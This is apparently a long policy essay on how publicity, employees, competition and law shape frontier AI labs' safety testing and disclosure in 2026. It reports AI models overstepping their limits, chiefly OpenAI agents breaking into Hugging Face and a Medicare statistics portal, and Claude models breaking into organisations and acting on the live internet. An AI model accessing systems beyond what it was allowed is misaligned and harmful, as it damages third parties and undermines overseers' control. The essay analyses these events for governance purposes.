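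The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how hard it looks. If two labs had equally risky models and only one of them searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, the more careful lab would probably report more incidents. Newspapers that ranked labs by incident count would penalise labs for searching. A shared reporting rule could fix this by setting which records a lab must check and how serious an event must be before it counts.

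### The Medicare portal and the 84-day delay

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The government made the breach public two weeks later. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

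The harm was limited, though OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed about its extent. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal existed to give statistics to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that its model had reached aggregate data and internal file names. Albanese added that the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Neither had evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

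Much of the criticism was about the delay. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion and the time it took to report it, which a common standard would have to treat separately. A reporting deadline is easy to write, but it doesn't help when the lab hasn't noticed the intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public ten days after the break-in but about a day after it had connected its agents to the breach, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a reporting deadline.

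### Who revealed what

| What became known in 2026 | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| The agents were running on OpenAI's models | OpenAI, July 21 |
| OpenAI had not noticed for about a week | Reuters, from sources, July 24 |
| Claude models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute, August 4 |
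| OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May | OpenAI, August 26 |
| Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth case | Anthropic, September 9 |
| An OpenAI model had entered the Medicare portal | Australian government, September 24 |

Journalists uncovered only one of these eight facts. The rest came from a lab, a victim or a government. This is unsurprising because most of the evidence is in the labs' own logs, which reporters cannot search. In the UK institute's case, unlike in the others, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The institute could report the case because it had run the test itself.

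If publicity depends on labs' own disclosures, it may also discourage them. Suppose a lab loses D in reputation and sales if it reports an incident, and F if outsiders expose it later. The chance of exposure is p. A lab that cares only about these losses will report the incident if

D < pF

If exposure would harm a lab three times as much as a voluntary report, the lab will report when it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance is high if an agent has broken into another company, because the victim may notice, but low if the lab has run a test carelessly. On this reasoning, press pressure will reveal break-ins but not weak elicitation, which matters more for judging whether labs' results are comparable.

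OpenAI's August report is a partial exception. The company could have kept quiet about the warnings in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put them in its headline. But METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, had independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day. Outside investigators raise p, which makes candour less damaging than silence even for a lab that cares only about its reputation. The Medicare case also supports this conclusion, because OpenAI's delay itself became a complaint.

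### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a signed statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's announcement differs somewhat on lobbying, accusing Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills. The announcement also objects to the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

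The signers disagree about most other questions in AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, although OpenAI's agents had broken into his company.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). Five days later there were more than 1,000, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Because these people chose to sign, the totals can't be used to estimate what share of experts or the public agrees with them.

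The campaign does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale of its kind on record. But the sale is a weak test of the campaign's influence, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the campaign's statement. Companies usually set the price of new shares the evening before trading starts, after weeks of collecting orders, so the statement, published that day, had little time to affect the price.

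The statement gives Anthropic little reason to adopt a common standard. Its introduction acknowledges that rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. The statement also names no test, threshold or auditor that would satisfy the signers. By contrast, the British lawmakers asked Google for specific changes, and anyone could later check whether Google had made them.

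OpenAI and Google might conclude from the campaign that it is safer to make fewer promises. The signers could reply that a promise means little if a company can drop it without criticism. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether labs that never made the promise are criticized too. If they aren't, a lab that signs up to a strict common standard risks being accused of breaking it, a risk its rivals can avoid by staying out.

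### Whether publicity leads to common standards

None of these cases produced a test or threshold that all three labs adopted. The labs moved in the same direction only on disclosure. Google published a model card like those its rivals already issued, and several companies reported accidents after OpenAI reported one. Other labs could copy OpenAI's new monitoring rules, since every lab that runs hacking tests needs a way to contain them, but OpenAI wrote those rules for itself, as Google did with its model cards.

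Scrutiny also hasn't prevented labs from retreating from their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the AI Safety Index's findings of such a retreat. Mistral, which was graded, objected that the index penalises open-weight developers and called it a risk for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. A company with a different business model can dismiss a bad grade by rejecting the grading criteria, but it is harder for a company to dismiss a rule it helped write.

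It's also impossible to tell from the dates which event moved the labs, because so much happened at once. The Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's training pause, the release of a much more capable model and the reported plan for a joint standards body all fell between July and September 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that public attention to AI risk surged in the same period, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and chief executives called for a slowdown. Separating the effect of publicity from the effect of the accident would require comparing publicized accidents with similar ones that stayed secret, and the secret ones are missing from the public record.

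Incidents change the industry more reliably when they alarm a government, because it can make demands of every company, whereas rivals can wait for one company's scandal to pass. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios credits that disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". Anthropic's announcement thus affected the terms on which its competitors could release models.

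## What employees have demanded and obtained

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can see logs and unreleased test results that reporters cannot. Since 2024 they have won more freedom to criticise their employers. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI workers signed a call for tools to slow AI development, which Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed. There is no public evidence that staff demands have changed a dangerous-capability test or a threshold.

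### Why labs might listen to their staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can easily move to a rival. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

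Staff at rival labs know one another because people move between them so often. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic, and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. These connections help a petition spread through several companies in days.

OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But they used that power to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of lacking candour, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

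People also leave for reasons that have little to do with safety. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A lab that wants to keep such people will pay them more or try to catch up with its rivals, but their departures give it no particular reason to do more safety testing.

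### What weakens their position

Many employees would lose money if their lab slowed down. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". If a strict shared test cut a lab's value by 2%, an employee with $10 million of its shares would lose $200,000. Some would accept that loss to reduce the risk of a disaster, but it would be hard to accept for someone who doubts that the test would help.

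Resignations also hurt some labs more than others. According to Zeki's figures, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, so it can easily replace a few people who resign in protest. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which should give its staff more leverage.

AI could further weaken employees' threat to quit. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. For now, this may give senior researchers more leverage, since a company loses more when someone who directs many AI agents leaves. The threat would lose most of its force if the agents could work without that person.

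Confidentiality terms limit what staff can disclose. A researcher can say publicly that they are worried, but usually can't publish the unreleased results that worried them.

### The right to criticise

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. Within a week, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

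Thirteen people followed this up in June with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had left it. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four things:

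- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

No lab adopted all four. The last is especially hard for a company to accept because it lets an employee decide when to reveal secrets. Anthropic accepted much of the first. In its October 2024 safety policy, it promised that its agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and it gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy.

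These concessions were easier to win than most because OpenAI gave up little by releasing its former staff from a promise, and it did not have to wait for Anthropic or Google to do the same.

### Whistleblower laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some lab employees since January 2026. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, the federal government or certain colleagues. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

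The protection for reporting breaches matters most for testing. The law forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own safety policies, so it should protect a tester who reports that a lab skipped a test it claimed to have run. A tester who only thinks the lab's tests are too weak would have to show that the weakness creates a specific and substantial danger.

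Other laws also protect whistleblowers. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. American law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Google's staff already had this protection, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed on the stock market.

There is little public evidence of how staff use these protections. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. No lab employee appears to have brought a public case under the Californian law. But confidential reports would not show up in the news, and the attorney general does not have to start publishing anonymous totals of them until 2027.

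### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

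akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list that day, counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous:

| Employer | Signers | Share of total | Senior signers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
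| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |

The number of signers had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). That equals about 6% of the number of researchers and engineers Zeki tracks, but the two groups only partly overlap because the signers include recruiters and sales staff. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been indifferent, or been afraid to sign.

The statement does not call for common evaluations, and it mentions tests only indirectly, where it says the new effort should build on existing work to monitor model releases. Several signers at Meta run safety evaluations, and one at Google, Matthew Rahtz, wrote that three years of testing AI capabilities had not prepared him for the recent pace. The signers left for later the question of how to measure the pace of development, though enforcing a limit on it would probably require a common measure.

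The statement also does not ask anyone to slow down immediately, despite headlines such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signers he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

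The petition had broad support, but it is a strange example of employee pressure because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Both men already had more influence over their companies than a petition could give them, so it is no surprise that both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported the endorsements a day after the petition's release.

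The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarised several objections from critics and found merit in them. One was regulatory capture, where large labs shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. The statement doesn't propose any rules, so it neither confirms nor refutes this. Another was that the signers were naive about China. They asked for an international effort but did not explain why China would join or how anyone would check that it had.

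The critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the labs could stop themselves. The signers answered that a lab that slows down alone loses ground. This is a reasonable defense of the labs' pace but a weaker excuse for not agreeing on tests. Common reporting, for example, doesn't require government action and would burden the labs far less than a pause. Schulman wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

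A week after the statement came out, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed it in a press release, *STATEMENT*, and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern, including the petition. The break-ins were probably the stronger reason, because both companies were investigating them at the time. The effect on pace did not last long, as OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the statement.

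### Two resignations in September

Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in early September that he was leaving. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He urged researchers at the labs to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

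Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he did not identify any test it had skipped. He warned that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

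Two Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning, criticising the whole industry under their own names, and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. In 2024, by contrast, some departing OpenAI staff feared losing their shares if they criticised the company.

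Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its own tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and to its scaling policy. It also said it would support a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace releases together. Anthropic does run these tests, but they don't answer Coxon's point about competition, because it chooses them and can change them. The same article mentions a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

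On September 14, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety. He too believed that AI could "kill us all" and wanted companies to coordinate to avoid a "manic race". His LinkedIn profile showed that he had left in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, which was sent outside business hours. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai also called on companies to be more transparent. He and Coxon had both signed the July statement.

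The labs' leaders gave a fuller answer on September 12, a few days after Coxon's post. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had supported him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, pointed out that they still had to agree on what "slow" meant and on what oversight by "embedded third-party evaluators" would involve. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

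Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this, since his resignation may have affected when the executives spoke more than what they believed. Shortly before he resigned, Pachocki had already warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An election was also approaching, and Congress was under pressure to act.

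### Military work at Google

Google employees' clearest victory and clearest defeat both concerned military contracts. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

In April 2026 Google signed a new deal that let the US military use its AI. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that around 600 employees had opposed it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to get limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked many senior people to act and "nearly all declined". He wrote in Transformer that his colleagues' influence had not produced "a single binding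 provision". Turner and several others resigned.

Turner thinks employees who sign a pledge and then stay when their company breaks it teach managers to ignore the next one. This is a serious problem for petitions about safety tests too. But the two campaigns also differed in size, and by 2026 Google was further behind its rivals and presumably had more to lose by turning away a large customer.

### Which demands worked

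| Demand | Kind | Labs that staff addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of OpenAI's silence agreements, 2024 | Free speech | OpenAI | Largely granted within a week |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Free speech | AI companies in general | Partly granted, later helped by law |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Military use | Google | Granted, then reversed |
| Pentagon deal, 2026 | Military use | Google | Refused |
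| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Pace | None directly; staff of all three labs petitioned the US government | Two company endorsements, no agreed slowdown |
| Support for California's Senate Bill 1047, 2024 | Testing | None directly; staff of five companies petitioned the governor | Governor vetoed the bill |

Staff at several labs have made the same demand at the same time, but they addressed their largest joint appeals to governments. The 2024 letter about Senate Bill 1047 came closest to calling for common evaluations. In it, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote that labs could feasibly test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm, but they did not ask the labs to use the same tests.

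A smaller dispute at Google more directly concerned everyday testing. When the company moved its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, some members feared they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and no longer know which questions to ask. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they asked to transfer to teams that were staying and that Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their work.

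If employees won any change in evaluation practice, it was most likely the closer access that Anthropic gave METR, and OpenAI gave four outside groups, that autumn. Staff warnings may have sped up both decisions. But METR was already working with the labs before Coxon resigned, and the summer's break-ins gave managers other reasons to let evaluators in.

Staff also influence tests in ways that leave no public trace, because they design and run the tests. For example, an engineer might persuade a manager to allow more attempts at a hacking task. Josh Engels, another signer of the July statement, instead left Google DeepMind for METR in August, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He plans to examine whether existing safeguards are adequate, and at METR he can study models from several labs rather than just one.

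## How competition and legal requirements have moved test commitments

Employees who wanted a slower pace appealed to governments because they believed no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state the same worry in their safety policies, and several of their promises now depend on what rivals do. Laws have led the labs to assess the same four dangers, but each lab still chooses its own tests and thresholds.

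### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

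The last two conditions are weaker than they sound. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway, so cutting its own figure to 60% would add little risk. At 60%, it would still be more protective than the rival. The promise to announce the change is more useful because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept it.

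Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. They also objected that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause, and its biggest changes since then have made its rules stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes these changes to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. Both reasons came from inside the company, and OpenAI paused its largest training run in response, without waiting for anyone else.

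Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. A rival without this monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI has not yet published the new framework it promised that month, so it is unclear whether the clause about rivals will survive.

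### Anthropic ends its promise to pause

Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons.

The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

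The second was political, as the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND considers its top security level, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, "currently not possible", and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

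These reasons support weaker promises about safeguards much better than weaker tests. A lab on its own can't build defences against a hostile state, but it can run a thorough test whatever its rivals do. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a reason to develop better shared tests. Anthropic wrote that uncertainty about its own results made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political reason was soon out of date, because the federal government took a much larger role that summer.

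Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. He also describes the risk that other labs will ask why they should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic staff had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and that Anthropic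 could have said so directly if it was.

Both accounts can be true. The old text allowed Anthropic to revise the policy, and most readers still took it as a promise. For a rival deciding whether to rely on it, the wording mattered less than Anthropic's power to change the policy as soon as it became too burdensome. The new version at least states what Anthropic would do and what it would require in return.

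Anthropic replaced the pause with public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One was to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who do so for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with reward programmes that ran between April and September. Other goals were easier. In April, Anthropic marked one as achieved because it had launched some ambitious security projects, then set more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Anthropic's progress is some evidence that a lab will work hard on safety without a threat to stop its own training. But the goals are Anthropic's own, and its competitors have no reason to adopt them.

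Readers of the new policy asked whether Anthropic could still pause. Anthropic clarified in April that it could pause at any time, and by July it had written into the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of the policy's conditions applied. Anthropic could still decide against pausing, so this wording adds little that a rival could count on.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

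Google DeepMind has no clause that lowers its requirements, but under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similar models have few protections, Google counts the extra risk from releasing its own as low. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

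This reasoning is sound for a single release, because protecting one model achieves little if an attacker can choose among three equally capable ones. But if all three labs reason this way, each can correctly conclude that its own safeguards make little difference and leave them off, even though safeguards on all three models would stop the attacker. Google acknowledges this problem in the framework, where it calls AI safety a global public good and says that some protections work only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

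The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the latest revision overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Version 3.1 was also the first that Google DeepMind published without a press release, so fewer people will have noticed what changed.

All three labs now take account of rivals, but in different ways. OpenAI reacts to a rival's unsafe release, Google compares the protections on public models, and Anthropic considers whether it is ahead and whether its rivals can show that their systems are safe. To apply any of these rules fairly, a lab needs comparable information about other labs' models, which common tests would provide.

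### A threshold declared to investors

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with an earlier version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the new filing, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected progress.

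The announcement was the first serious test of the promises that replaced the pause. Anthropic had promised to delay if it had a clear lead, or if its rivals could all make strong safety arguments and it could not. But its best public model had tied with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index in October, and in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described such arguments as an "aspirational north star". On the public evidence, neither condition applied, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having to delay. On December 2, Anthropic still listed July's version of the policy as current.

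The episode also suggests that securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose safety-testing thresholds they expect to cross, because a company that sells shares to the public can be sued if its prospectus leaves out something important. Five days before the filing, METR had written that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an earlier warning level, so the company also knew that outsiders were watching.

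Investor disclosure rules require a company to describe its risks but not to run any particular test. They also affect the three labs unevenly. OpenAI is still private. Google's parent earns most of its money from other businesses, so a test result that would be important to Anthropic's shareholders may not matter to Google's. And companies usually protect themselves by listing every risk they can think of, which makes the real warnings hard to pick out.

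### Customers, insurers and reputation

Business customers could reward labs for better tests, but their purchases show little sign that they do. Anthropic gets the best safety grades and the largest share of API spending on models, but its models also lead the general ability rankings, which is enough to explain the sales. The market for open-weight models is clearer evidence because its best-selling developers publish no safety policy. US businesses still spent 89% of their open-model money on Chinese models.

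A large customer can also press a lab to loosen its restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. That dispute was about military use of the model rather than testing, but it shows that a lab can lose a customer by keeping a restriction.

Insurers have a better reason to care about safety testing, because they pay when something goes wrong. Nuclear operators' premiums depend on their inspection grades, and AI companies' premiums could work the same way. So far insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk than to grade it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties cover to an audit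 against a written standard for AI agents that businesses use. These agents fail often enough for an insurer to estimate the losses, but there are no past losses from AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a premium.

Reputation has had a clearer effect, at least on the form of the labs' policies. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says some companies have since adopted similar filters against biological weapons. But ten months after OpenAI added its clause about rivals, Anthropic gave up a firmer promise, so labs may copy each other's exceptions as readily as their safeguards.

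Grades from outside groups may put some pressure on AI companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an interest in saying so. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not, and three of those four got failing grades, so the pressure seems weakest on the companies that most need it.

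### Developers close behind

In the summer 2026 index, the three labs each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that xAI reported no tests of AI research ability and had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and the reviewers thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. The index did not cover Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no policy from Moonshot.

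A slow test takes up a larger share of a lab's lead when its rivals are close behind. If a human uplift trial delays a release by one month, a lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival loses a twelfth of the time in which it would have had the best model, while a lab that is two months ahead loses half. If the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, the same delay takes up about 15% of a leading lab's lead over models that anyone can download. A lab can shorten the delay by starting its tests during training, but a later version of the model may behave differently from the one it tested.

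A lab behind the leaders can also make the test less useful. A leading lab's safeguards protect the public only until another developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can then recall. Under Google's and OpenAI's reasoning about added risk, the leading labs can then relax their safeguards too. This matters less for the worst dangers if only the strongest models pose them, and less where a government can keep a model off its market.

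Meta is a different kind of follower because it has a safety framework and sells closed models alongside its open ones. Between the index's two latest editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Competition with the same three leaders evidently does not push every follower in the same direction.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Testing it calls for | Who chooses the method | Status in December 2026 |
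|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assessment of four named risks and any others the developer finds, with outside evaluators in many cases | The lab, within general rules on quality | A voluntary way to meet binding duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessment under the lab's own published framework | The lab | In force since January 2026 |
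| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The lab | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Government access to models before release | Government testers | An order to federal agencies, which a president can revoke |
| CAISI agreements | Tests of models that labs submit | CAISI | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute agreements | Tests of models that labs submit | The institute | Voluntary |

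The EU code is the most demanding of these. It covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must assess these risks before putting a model on the European market and report to the Commission's AI Office. They must try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out a model's abilities. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

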